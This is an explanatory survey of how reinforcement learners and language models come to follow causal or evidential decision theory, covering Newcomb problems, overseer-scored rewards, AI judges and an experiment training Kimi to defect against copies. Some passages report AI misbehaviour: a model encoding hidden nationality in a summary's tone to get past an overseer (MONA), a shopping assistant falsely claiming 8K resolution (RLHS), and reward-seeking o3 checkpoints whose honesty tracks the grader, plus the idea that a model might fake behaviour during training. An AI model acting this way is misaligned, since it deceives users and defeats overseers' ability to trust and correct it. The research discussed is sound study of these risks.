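Most Bayesian reinforcement learning agents do not treat their own actions as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains that researchers in this field usually leave the agent out of the probability model and treat an action as an input that selects one probability distribution from a set. The agent updates its beliefs on what it observes after acting, but not on its choice of action. This has the same effect as using do(a), so the agent behaves as causal decision theory prescribes, given its own model.

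The agent's model may still lead it to one-box. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, the box is full half of the time whatever the agent does. Under the second, it is full 90% of the time after one-boxing and 10% of the time after two-boxing. The agent one-boxes five times and finds the box full each time. Each full box is 1.8 times as likely under the second hypothesis, so the agent's probability for that hypothesis rises to 95%. Its expected payoff is now about 8.8 from one-boxing and 6.2 from two-boxing. Like the learner that Kosoy described, the agent takes one box because its model represents the choice as the cause of the money.

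Agents of this kind can also form beliefs about other agents. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that if such agents all use Thompson sampling over a suitable class of environments, they come arbitrarily close to playing a Nash equilibrium. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. If the game repeats forever, lasting cooperation can also be an equilibrium, because defecting now may cause the other player to defect later. Cooperation in a repeated game is therefore not a sign that an agent follows evidential decision theory.

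### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that include themselves in the world they are learning about. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that specifies both how the agent acts and how everything else responds. After each step, the agent updates on both its own action and what it observed.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. Suppose the agent assigns 60% probability to universes where the other player is a copy of itself and 40% to universes where the other player tosses a coin. Beforehand, it considers itself equally likely to cooperate or defect, so it gives the other player a 0.5 probability of cooperating. That probability rises to 0.8 if the agent conditions on its own cooperation and falls to 0.2 if it conditions on its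 own defection. Cooperating then has an expected value of 0.6 points and defecting 0.4, so the agent cooperates. If it kept the probability at 0.5 for both actions, cooperating would be worth 0 and defecting 1, so it would defect.

The agent's Bayesian beliefs don't require it to make the first calculation. Meulemans and colleagues describe both options and choose the evidential one because it allows forms of cooperation that CDT rules out, and because it suits current language models and world models, which estimate conditional probabilities and have no easy way to represent interventions. The first reason concerns the rule's results and the second concerns convenience, so neither would persuade someone who thinks defecting is the rational choice.

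An agent can predict its own actions without treating them as evidence about anyone else. Self-AIXI is one example. It is a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that considers every computable environment and favours simple ones. Self-AIXI learns to predict what it will do, but it keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, so deciding to cooperate can't change what it expects a copy of itself to do.

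The embedded agents' preference for simplicity connects the two sets of beliefs. A universe that runs the same program twice has a shorter description than one that runs two unrelated programs of the same length, so the agents give it a higher prior probability. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

The agent must also be able to represent itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses joint AIXI, which uses one model to predict both its actions and its observations. Computing its actions is harder than computing any world it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains it, and it can fail to learn some sequences of actions and observations. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this with reflective oracles, theoretical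 devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. Their agents' predictions then converge to the truth.

That convergence applies only to the history that actually occurs. An agent that always cooperates may never find out what would happen if it defected, so a false belief about defection could keep it cooperating.

Behaviour alone can't establish that such an agent is evidential either. Meulemans and colleagues point out that one could copy all its predictions into a single environment model and give that model to a standard agent. The standard agent would make the same choices, even though it would be certain of its model and treat its actions as inputs. The two agents' choices would differ if uncertainty led them to explore, because only the embedded agent would be uncertain.

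### An infra-Bayesian agent that takes one box

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests an agent with a different rule for choosing. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy helped develop, allows for uncertainty to which the agent can't assign probabilities. The agent works out each policy's expected reward in the worst world it can't rule out, and chooses the policy with the highest result. If one slot machine pays between 30% and 70% of the time and another between 40% and 80%, the agent plays the second, because its worst case is 40% rather than 30%.

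In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 1 and the opaque box contains 10 or nothing. One-boxing therefore pays 10 or 0, and two-boxing pays 11 or 1. The predictor reads the agent's policy with accuracy α. If the agent takes one box with probability p, its expected reward is:

> 10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

The expected payoff rises with p when 20α is greater than 11, so one-boxing is best when the accuracy α is above 0.55. The agent switched to one-boxing at that accuracy. At 90% accuracy, always taking one box is worth 9 and always taking both is worth 2.

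The programmers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It applied the formula to a list of policies and chose the one with the highest value. The set-up was fully specified, which left only one world to consider, so the worst-case expected value was the same as the ordinary expected value. Any program that compares policies by expected reward would make the same choices, even without infra-Bayesianism.

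According to the paper, the agent one-boxes "for the correct reason", whereas EDT one-boxes without modelling the causes accurately. The switch at 0.55 doesn't support this, because an EDT agent that expects to make the same choice every time, but doesn't yet know which, would switch at the same point. It compares 10α for one-boxing with 10(1 − α) + 1 for two-boxing, and these are equal at α = 0.55.

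The agent's calculation doesn't represent causes either. The formula gives the chance of each prediction under each policy, but not why policies and predictions are correlated. For example, the same procedure applied to the smoking lesion makes the agent abstain if the programmers enter the earlier cancer rates (80% for a policy of smoking and 20% for a policy of abstaining), and smoke if they enter 50% for both. The programmers have to know which figures describe the effects of the policy.

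In the paper's Newcomb problem, the people who supplied the model entered the right figures, because the predictor reads the policy and so the policy does cause the prediction. The paper also reports that the same approach finds the best policy in Death in Damascus, which requires randomising. EDT has no reason to randomise there if Death predicts both choices equally well. "Policy optimisation with a correct model" therefore fairly describes the agent, but people supplied the model, including whatever makes the agent's reason correct.

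### What recorded rewards measure

Other learners are trained on records of past choices and estimate E[reward | action], the average reward that followed each action. This is EDT's formula, but the estimate depends on how the people in the records chose.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a greedy casino that has two slot machines. Hidden factors influence both which machine a player feels inclined to choose and how often that machine pays:

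| How players choose a machine | Share of plays that pay |
|---|---|
| They follow their inclination | 15% |
| An experimenter assigns machines at random | 30% |
| They go against their inclination | 45% |

Random assignment gives 30% because it matches the player's inclination half of the time.

Suppose that each win pays $1 and that a player can take 20 cents instead of playing. A learner that relies on records of ordinary customers will value a play at 15 cents and take the 20 cents, while one that relies on the experiment will value a play at 30 cents and play. The 15-cent estimate is right for a customer who intends to play as usual, but a program that picks a machine with a random number generator should use the 30-cent estimate, since it has no inclination for the casino to exploit. EDT can recommend the right choice to both, provided that each conditions on how they are choosing.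 If the program applied the customers' average to itself, it would wrongly take the 20 cents.

Bareinboim and colleagues recommend that the player note which machine they were about to choose, then pick the machine with the highest expected reward given that intention. To learn these rewards, an experimenter can interrupt players just before they act, record their intended choice and assign a machine at random. In this example, the player learns to go against their inclination and wins 45% of the time, which is more often than with random play.

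The paper calls this a counterfactual criterion because it concerns what would happen if someone about to choose one machine played the other. But once the player has noticed their intention, it is an ordinary observation, like the smoker's craving in the tickle defence. CDT and EDT then both recommend the other machine. Bareinboim and colleagues show that standard planning methods can solve such problems if the intended action is part of the state. The method assumes that the casino responds only to the first inclination. If the casino could foresee the player's final choice, it could make that machine pay less too.

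### Exploration as a randomised experiment

A learner that sometimes acts at random runs an experiment like the casino's. If nothing that affects the reward also affects the random draw, then in those rounds:

> E[reward | a] = E[reward | do(a)]

The learner can therefore estimate causal effects by taking plain averages, without any model of causes. The equation fails if the random numbers are linked to the reward, for example because a predictor has the same seed. It also applies only to the random rounds. A casino player who follows their inclination in 90% of rounds and chooses at random in the rest wins 16.5% of the time overall, much closer to 15% than to 30%.

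As with Q-learning, exploration also corrects estimates that a learner would otherwise never test. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If it wrongly predicts that it will get nothing for choosing the $10 bill, it takes the $5 bill and never discovers the mistake. Everitt et al. and Meulemans et al. both require the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability, which ensures that the conditional expectation exists but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate.

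Exploration is the usual remedy, but as Oesterheld has commented, it tends to produce behaviour like CDT's in Newcomb-like problems. If a learner chooses by tossing a fair coin against a policy-reading predictor, two-boxing leads by 10 to 5 in its records, as before. A learner that applies EDT's formula to those records therefore takes both boxes.

Records from other players can have the opposite effect. Suppose a share h of the players always make the same choice, half of them one-boxing and half two-boxing, and the rest toss a coin each time. The predictor knows each player's policy. The averages in the records are then:

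> One-boxing: 5 + 5h
>
> Two-boxing: 10 − 5h

If 80% of the players have fixed habits, one-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing averages 6, and if only 20% do, the averages are reversed. The learner uses the same formula on both sets of records, but it learns to take one box only if more than half of the players have fixed habits.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Models that learn by imitating experts can draw false conclusions from their own behaviour. Ortega and colleagues explain this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

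If the model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random but predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because in the recordings an opened box always contained one. It actually finds the prize half of the time. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, it doesn't take the choice as evidence about where the prize is, and it predicts a 50% chance of finding it.

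The mistake can outlast bad results. In a second example, a player chooses among five slot machines. The best one pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and chooses it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model imitates the expert without this knowledge, plays machine 3 and wins nothing. Its probability that machine 3 is the best then changes as follows:

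| How the model treats its own choice | Before playing | After playing and losing |
|---|---|---|
| As the expert's choice | 20% | 33% |
| As an intervention | 20% | 8% |

In the first row, the choice is strong evidence that machine 3 is the best, because the expert would be six times as likely to choose it if it were. The loss is evidence against this by a factor of only three. The model therefore assigns a higher probability to machine 3 being the best because it played that machine, even though it lost.

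Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model treated its own choices as the expert's, it mostly played a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those, it chose machine 3 in 19 rounds and won only 5 times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each run. Three runs are only an illustration, but they agree with the calculation.

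They suggest that language models may make similar mistakes, because these models learn from text by people who often knew things the text doesn't reveal. A model that has just written a confident answer may continue as if the writer had known it to be true. Oesterheld found this interesting but thought it needed more evidence as an explanation of why language models invent facts.

The problem disappears if the model can observe whatever guided the expert. Otherwise, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act and then asking the expert what they would have done in the same position. Training corrects the model's prediction of the expert's action, so the model learns how to continue after its own choices. The expert must be available during training. Ortega and colleagues did not solve the problem of learning from recordings alone.

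Their solution uses do(a), but it doesn't make the model follow CDT. Oesterheld describes the problem as a mismatch between training and use. The choice depends on the prize's location in the recordings, but not when the model is choosing. Anyone who knows this can correct the prediction by treating the choice and the location as independent, without taking a position on CDT. An EDT agent that conditions on choosing without knowing the location also predicts a 50% chance of a prize.

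The embedded agent in the prisoner's dilemma also treats its action as evidence about something that the action doesn't cause. It isn't deluded if it faces a copy, because the two players' choices still match when it acts. Comparing predictions with results can distinguish the two cases. The model trained on the expert predicts a prize every time but finds one only half the time. An embedded agent that is certain it faces a copy predicts 1 point for cooperating, and gets it. A follower of CDT can accept that prediction and still recommend defecting, because the prediction's accuracy doesn't settle whether the agent should use it to choose.

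## Learners rewarded by an overseer's judgement

In most of the problems so far, the learner's reward was the payoff itself. When developers can't measure the payoff, they often have an overseer estimate how good an action was and train the learner on that estimate. The overseer's decision theory can then determine what the learner does.

### Acting on an overseer's approval

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano described an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each action after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate every action, because Arthur predicts the ratings.

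Christiano argues for this design partly because it lets designers put off the question of which decision theory to use until an unforeseen situation raises it. A machine that pursues a fixed goal might never correct a bad choice by its designers. An approval-directed agent in such a situation does whatever its overseer most approves of, so the overseer has to settle the question, at least implicitly, by rating the actions.

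Ratings also have to reflect the stakes. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and all others 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh instead give a very low rating to driving onto a bridge that will collapse and penalize excessive caution only slightly.

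All-or-nothing ratings would also determine the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an overseer looks inside the opaque box and gives 1 to whichever choice pays more given its contents. Two-boxing always gets the 1, since it pays $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. Even an agent that follows EDT would take both boxes to maximise this rating. Oesterheld excludes such cases by assuming that the score is an estimate of the utility achieved.

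### Two decision theories in one system

Oesterheld's model is a causal graph with these arrows:

> causal past → action → causal future
>
> past and future → overseer's observation
>
> action, observation and private information → score

In Newcomb's problem, the causal past includes whatever the predictor read and what is in the box. The overseer knows everything the agent knows, and also has private information about how to calculate the score, such as values that the agent's program can't represent.

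Write R for the score, a for the action, o for the overseer's observation and e for the private information. The overseer and the agent can each use either theory:

> Overseer using EDT: R = E[U | a, o, e]
>
> Overseer using CDT: R = E[U | do(a), o, e]
>
> Agent using EDT: choose the a with the highest E[R | a]
>
> Agent using CDT: choose the a with the highest E[R | do(a)]

Oesterheld proved which decision theory describes the system's choices in two extreme cases, one where the overseer can tell from an observation exactly how much utility there was, and one where the overseer's only information about the utility is the system's action.

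### An overseer who sees the money

Suppose the overseer counts the agent's winnings. Once the overseer has the total, knowing the action adds nothing:

> E[U | a, o, e] = E[U | do(a), o, e] = E[U | o, e]

Overseers who follow CDT and EDT therefore give the same score, and only the agent's theory can make a difference. For an agent that follows CDT, the proof goes like this:

1. E[R | do(a)] is the average of the possible scores, weighted by how probable each observation would be if someone forced the action.
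2. By the equation above, each score equals E[U | do(a), o, e], whichever formula the overseer used.
3. The average of these estimates is E[U | do(a)], so the agent chooses as CDT recommends.

Step 3 uses the law of total expectation, under which an estimate made now equals the probability-weighted average of the estimates one might make after learning more. For example, someone who knows only that the agent took one box expects winnings of $900,000. Looking in the box will change this estimate to $1,000,000 with probability 0.9 or to $0 with probability 0.1, and the weighted average of these is $900,000.

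The law applies only if the estimates and the weights come from the same probability distribution. The proof needs step 2 because an EDT overseer's estimates and a CDT agent's weights come from different distributions. For an agent that follows EDT, the same proof works with a in place of do(a) and ends at E[U | a].

Both equalities in the equation are necessary. Suppose the predictor is right 50.05% of the time and the overseer sees only the choice. One-boxing and two-boxing then have the same conditional expectation, $500,500, so learning the choice doesn't change an EDT overseer's estimate of the winnings. But forcing the agent to take both boxes would still add $1,000, so a CDT overseer would score two-boxing higher.

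### An overseer who sees only the choice

Suppose someone secretly invests the winnings in things that increase the utility function, so the overseer never learns how much money there was. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an overseer who follows EDT scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000.

An agent that follows CDT takes one box. It knows it can't change what is in the box, but taking one box causes the overseer to award it a score of 900,000.

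An overseer who follows CDT and thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty gives one-boxing a score of 500,000 and two-boxing a score of 501,000. An agent that follows EDT and maximises this score then takes both boxes, even though one-boxing is still evidence that it will get more money.

In these cases, the action affects the score directly and nothing else links the two, so E[R | a] equals E[R | do(a)] and the agent's decision theory makes no difference. By the law of total expectation, averaging over the overseer's private information gives E[U | a] for an EDT overseer and E[U | do(a)] for a CDT one. This assumes that the private information is independent of the action, which would not hold if it included a tip about the prediction.

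The table gives all eight combinations for the 90% predictor. Where CDT applies, it assumes a 50% chance that the box is full.

| Overseer sees | Agent | Overseer | Expected score, one box | Expected score, both boxes | System's choice matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The money | CDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | CDT |
| The money | CDT | EDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | CDT |
| The money | EDT | CDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | EDT |
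| The money | EDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | EDT |
| Only the choice | CDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | CDT |
| Only the choice | CDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | EDT |
| Only the choice | EDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | CDT |
| Only the choice | EDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | EDT |

### The causal overseer's predicament

An overseer who accepts CDT may have to choose between giving accurate scores and giving scores that encourage what CDT recommends. If this overseer sees only the agent's choice, the most accurate scores are 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both, so the agent learns to take one box.

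The overseer can encourage two-boxing by using the causal formula instead, but the scores are then 400,000 too low for one-boxers and 400,000 too high for two-boxers. Oesterheld suggests that the overseer might accept this, since the main goal is arguably to get the agent to choose correctly. Counting the money would make the scores accurate, but then the choice would depend on the agent's theory. An overseer who follows EDT doesn't face this conflict, because the accurate scores also reward the choice that EDT recommends.

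Reward models are programs trained to predict how good an output is, and their developers usually want them to be accurate. A reward model trained to predict winnings from choices alone would learn E[U | a], even if all its developers believed in CDT. The choice with the highest predicted winnings would depend on whose choices were in the training data, as it does for other learners trained on records.

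*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a judge's calibrated probability as the reward, meaning that the probability should match how often the predicted label occurs in the judge's data. Such a judge should favour one-boxing if the labels recorded who became rich in Newcomb's problem with an action-reading predictor, but two-boxing if they recorded which choices a panel of causal decision theorists approved of. These predictions are inferences from Oesterheld's model, and the 2026 paper's experiments concern other tasks.

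### Between the extremes

Many overseers learn something from both the action and its results. Oesterheld does not solve these mixed cases, but advises designers to give such an overseer the same decision theory as the agent.

One simple mixture is easy to calculate. Suppose the overseer sees the money with probability v and otherwise sees only the choice, and the agent doesn't know which will happen. If the agent follows CDT and the overseer follows EDT, the expected score for one-boxing exceeds that for two-boxing by:

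> (1 − v) × 799,000 − v × 1,000

The agent takes one box unless v is above 99.875%. If the theories are swapped, it takes one box whenever v is above 0.125%. The thresholds are extreme because of the size of the prize. With payoffs of 0, 5, 10 and 15, the CDT agent takes one box when v is below 37.5%, and the EDT agent does so when v is above 62.5%.

The agent's decision theory can also determine its choice when the overseer sees less than the full result. For example, an overseer who looks inside the opaque box gives the same score whether it uses CDT or EDT, because the box's contents and the agent's choice together determine the winnings.

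Oesterheld's proofs cover a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. They also assume that the agent already has a model of the world and uses either CDT or EDT to maximise its score. Q-learning and REINFORCE have no such model and use neither theory, so the table doesn't directly apply to them.

The earlier results on those learners fill part of this gap. If the overseer sees only the choice and gives each action a fixed score, the reward no longer depends on the policy. Q-learning with enough exploration and REINFORCE should then both learn to favour the action with the higher score. If the reward is the money itself, their behaviour depends on what the predictor reads, as before.

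An overseer's scores may also change during training. Suppose the predictor reads the policy, and an EDT overseer knows that the learner one-boxes with probability p. With the smaller payoffs, this overseer scores one-boxing at 10p and two-boxing at 10p + 5, so REINFORCE learns to take both boxes even though the overseer uses EDT.

### Reward models and AI judges

Language models now often oversee other language models, or themselves. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers during training by scoring them against a rubric. For Kimi K3, a judge writes a rubric and ranks candidate answers in a tournament of paired comparisons.

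Oesterheld's result suggests that when such a judge scores a plan without seeing its consequences, the judge's decision theory will shape what the trained model does. A forum commenter quoted earlier thought that PPO "creates EDT" when another model assigns the rewards, but by this reasoning that would be true only if the other model used EDT to score actions. The closest experiments vary what an overseer sees, but they don't use Newcomb-like problems.

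In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from a simulated customer, who gave them either immediately after the conversation or after seeing a simulation of how the purchase turned out. They scored the true result as −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer required, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

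With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. With simulated outcomes, the true score rose above zero. This shows that what an overseer sees of the consequences can change what a model learns. The comparison doesn't distinguish CDT from EDT, because the assistant's advice caused the bad purchases.

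In a Newcomb-like problem with simulated outcomes, the choice that scores higher would depend on the simulator. One-boxing would score higher if the simulator filled the box to match the choice 90% of the time, and two-boxing would score higher if it filled the box half of the time regardless of the choice. The action affects the score only through the simulation, so the agent's decision theory would again make no difference, though this too is an inference. The agent's theory can determine the choice when the overseer sees real outcomes instead. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses real outcomes to train forecasters, rewarding each forecast according to what happened.

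*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) recommends the opposite for future systems whose strategies people can't understand. Its method trains an agent on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's approval, which must not depend on what the step led to. This is meant to stop agents from learning plans that earn high rewards in ways the overseer doesn't notice.

In one test of MONA, a model wrote a summary of a loan application that was meant to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to accept or reject the loan. Nationality perfectly predicted the decision that earned the reward. The model hid the nationality in the tone of its summary under ordinary reinforcement learning, but not under MONA. However, it hid such signals again when the experimenters based approval on the decision that a frozen model made after reading the summary.

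Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent faults within a single step, such as flattering a user. Hindsight can help with these faults. The choice between the two methods could also affect behaviour in Newcomb-like problems. If approval comes before any results, the overseer's decision theory should determine what the learner does, but if real results determine the reward, the learner's behaviour should depend on its own way of responding to them.

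It therefore matters which theory AI judges favour. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 samples. In an informal survey from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, all seven models took one box in Newcomb's problem, and those that answered the smoking lesion problem chose to smoke. The survey suggests that human raters may have rewarded such answers in training, but didn't test this.

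Oesterheld's proofs don't cover FDT. But if the score depends only on the action, an agent that maximises it will take the highest-scoring action whatever theory produced the score. A judge that applied FDT should therefore train a model to take one box and to smoke. A model that endorses FDT might not apply it when grading, though, since a rubric might reward clear writing or careful argument instead.

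A judge could also acquire a decision theory from the people who train it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model trained on expert ratings of critiques of arguments, as a step towards better AI reasoning in fields such as decision theory. Before training, the judge gave very high ratings to 29% of the worst model-written critiques in one test set. After training, it gave none of them such ratings. If the experts' views on CDT and EDT influenced their ratings, the judge might learn those views and pass them on. The researchers have not yet trained other models against the judge, and they expect such models to find ways to exploit its weaknesses.

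All of this assumes the trained model aims for a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found evidence that training can produce this aim. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, and trained two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of fictional documents. In one set, graders rewarded a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed these preferences.

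Later checkpoints sided with the grader more often than earlier ones, and the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A model like this might take one box in Newcomb's problem because it expects approval from a judge who favors evidential decision theory, and choose differently when it thinks nobody is grading.

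## Testing whether a trained model keeps the decision theory its training favours

A model that learns to defect in its training games may not have learned CDT. Højmark and colleagues mention a simpler case of this kind. A learner was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and both behaviours earn the same reward unless the coin is moved.

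Several ways of deciding similarly lead to defection in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. After training on such games, a model might have learned:

- a habit of defecting in games that resemble the training games
- a rule of thumb, such as choosing whatever pays more against each move the other player could make
- CDT itself, which it would apply to new problems and might defend in discussion
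- an aim of scoring well with whatever grades it

If all four lead to defection equally often, the update rule doesn't favour one over another. The outcome then depends partly on what the model could do before this training. A language model's pretraining data includes many arguments for and against CDT, so further training may only need to make the model rely on some of them more often.

### Training Kimi K2.6 to defect against its copies

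The research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (a commenter calls its author Oak) tested whether such training also changes a model's general views. Each of its 32 prompts describes a one-off game against another instance of Kimi K2.6 that reads the same prompt. In one, two vendors at a fair each decide whether to hold their price or slash it, and in another, each instance writes a haiku and the score depends only on which haikus mention a river.

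In half of the prompts, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points, as in the earlier payoffs. In the other half, it earns 10. None of the prompts contains words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game. Four prompts also state that the model's choice has no direct or causal effect on the other player's.

Training adjusted a rank-32 adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. At each of 70 steps, the program sampled a group of 16 attempts at every prompt, making 512 attempts per step. It graded each attempt against the rest of its group, and this method of grading favours defection. A group in which every attempt makes the same choice produces no update, so it helped that how often Kimi cooperated before training varied between prompts.

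The note includes one answer to the price game from each of three stages. At steps 1 and 35, Kimi writes that slashing its price pays more whatever the other vendor does, but that two identical instances will choose alike, so it holds its price. At step 70, it still mentions the identical instance, but writes that both will see that slashing is better and that its own choice can't influence the other vendor, so it slashes. This last answer uses CDT's reasoning without naming CDT.

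### What changed in its answers

When asked for its favourite decision theory, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT after training, in a comparison based on 1,000 samples. The theories that it named instead were mostly FDT and UDT, and seldom EDT. Some narrower questions produced these results:

| Question | Answer counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma? | Yes | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
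| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour in that dilemma? | Yes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Given that LessWrong users prefer one-boxing by about nine to one, do you agree more with EDT or CDT? | CDT | 118 of 997 | 253 of 998 |
| Are LessWrong users systematically overconfident? | Yes | 80 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

LessWrong is an online forum whose users mostly favour cooperating with a copy. The first two rows are hard to reconcile if Kimi had acquired a settled view, because a model that thinks cooperating is irrational should also say that the forum recommends irrational behaviour. According to the note, Kimi talked itself into agreeing with the forum in its reasoning on the second question.

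The note also used DTBench, a set of questions about decision theory that includes 130 on attitudes. Each answer counts as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After training, 24 answers moved from EDT-only to CDT-only, 2 moved the other way, and 1 moved from neither to CDT-only. The net shift away from EDT was about 32% of the answers that had been EDT-only.

Of the 24 answers, 8 concerned problems with several parties, 7 concerned predictors, 3 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, and 3 concerned stag hunts, in which cooperating gives the best outcome but only if the other player cooperates too. The last 3 were abstract, as were both answers that moved towards EDT. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that the shift spread to other problems, but very little evidence that Kimi's abstract views changed. The evidence for a change in its abstract views comes mainly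 from the question about its favourite theory.

These counts also use only one answer per question, and Kimi's answers to the same question vary. On the question about one-boxing on LessWrong, CDT's share of answers rose from 12% to 25% after training. Comparing one answer from before training with one from after would show a switch to CDT about 22% of the time and a switch away from it about 9% of the time. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce 24 switches one way and 2 the other, but many of the 24 may reflect a moderate change in the probability of each answer rather than a reversed opinion.

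The note presents these results as a demonstration that the effect is possible. The environments were very simple, and the author designed them to produce the effect with few resources. Companies are unlikely to train models on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. In more general multi-agent training, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, though there may be much more training overall. Further training might also easily override the effect. The note has no good estimate of how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

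### Other explanations for the shift

Two commenters on the Kimi note thought that FDT would probably recommend defection in this setting too. One possible reason is that if a model wants the update to reinforce its attempt, choosing for every copy at once, as FDT does, gains nothing from cooperation. A group whose members all act alike produces no update, and in a mixed group the update favours the defectors.

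But the prompts offer points and don't mention averages. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a follower of FDT as considering what would happen if every follower received the same recommendation. A follower who wants the points in the prompt would therefore cooperate, so FDT's recommendation depends on whether the model's goals concern the points or the update. One commenter suggested repeating the experiment with a full explanation of the grading in the prompt.

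The 16 games with a prize of 10 complicate this further. If both copies cooperate with probability p and draw their moves independently, each expects:

> p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × (−1) + (1 − p)p × 10 = 9p − 8p²

The expected score is highest when the probability of cooperating, p, is 9/16. It is then about 2.5 points, compared with 1 point for always cooperating. The best shared policy in these games therefore defects 44% of the time. EDT also recommends cooperating in these games only if the chance that the copies make the same move exceeds 11/12, compared with 3/4 in the games with a prize of 2. Defection in half of the training games is therefore weaker evidence for CDT than it seems.

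The same calculation affects a remedy the note proposes, which is to train the model to pick the policy that would best serve its own interests if every instance in its position followed it. The note predicts that such a model would cooperate every time, leaving no defectors to reinforce. That is right when the prize is 2, but when it is 10 the best policy is to randomise, and the program would reinforce the attempts that happened to defect. The note describes this problem for a prize of 4, where the best policy cooperates 75% of the time, and suggests giving the model an external source of random numbers. But the program would still reward attempts that defected when the random number required cooperation.

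One of the commenters who raised the point about FDT also suggested that Kimi might move towards CDT anyway, because the argument from CDT to defection is more direct and people generally associate the two. Training that makes defection more likely could then also make the model more likely to praise CDT, without teaching it to compare causal effects. Another commenter said that training works something like Bayesian updating, favouring whatever parameters would have made the rewarded behaviour probable, and that those parameters "run something CDT-ish".

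The seven switched answers about predictors are weak evidence that the model learned more than an association with defecting, since no training game included a predictor. The evidence is weak because, as the note points out, the twin game has the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem, with defecting corresponding to taking the second box. A model that had learned to take the extra point could give the CDT answer to both.

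The method lowered the average reward, but this need not mean it is broken, because each update improves the policy against the current version of its copies, as in Newcomb's problem. DTBench's ability questions also showed little sign of general damage. Kimi answered just under 90% of them correctly after training, and the author could hardly distinguish the drop from noise.

The objection is more convincing as advice to developers. Those who want copies to work together can reward the whole team, and the author thinks companies probably do this when they train groups of agents. So the experiment shows that one method of assigning credit can affect a model's views, but not that reinforcement learning has this effect under every method.

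### Would a reward-seeking model be causal?

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argued in March 2026 that models which seek reward will probably behave as CDT recommends. Such models would defect against copies of themselves and break promises that nothing forces them to keep. The argument has three steps:

1. Reinforcement learning usually draws each action at random once the policy is fixed. The action then gives the algorithm no evidence about what a copy will do, so training rewards CDT's choices.
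2. This doesn't prove that the trained model follows CDT. The model could fake CDT during training, or acquire some other tendency that happened to go with high reward.
3. But suppose the model seeks reward on the current episode, meaning the reward that reinforces its present actions. If it gave up some of that reward to cooperate with copies in other episodes, training would weaken this tendency, as it does when the program grades each copy only on its own score.

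A commenter on the Redwood Research blog attributed the link with CDT to the way training randomises actions. The commenter also concluded that a model that understands its situation could decide to use FDT to maximise its reward, knowing that its actions are evidence about the environment in deployment but not in training.

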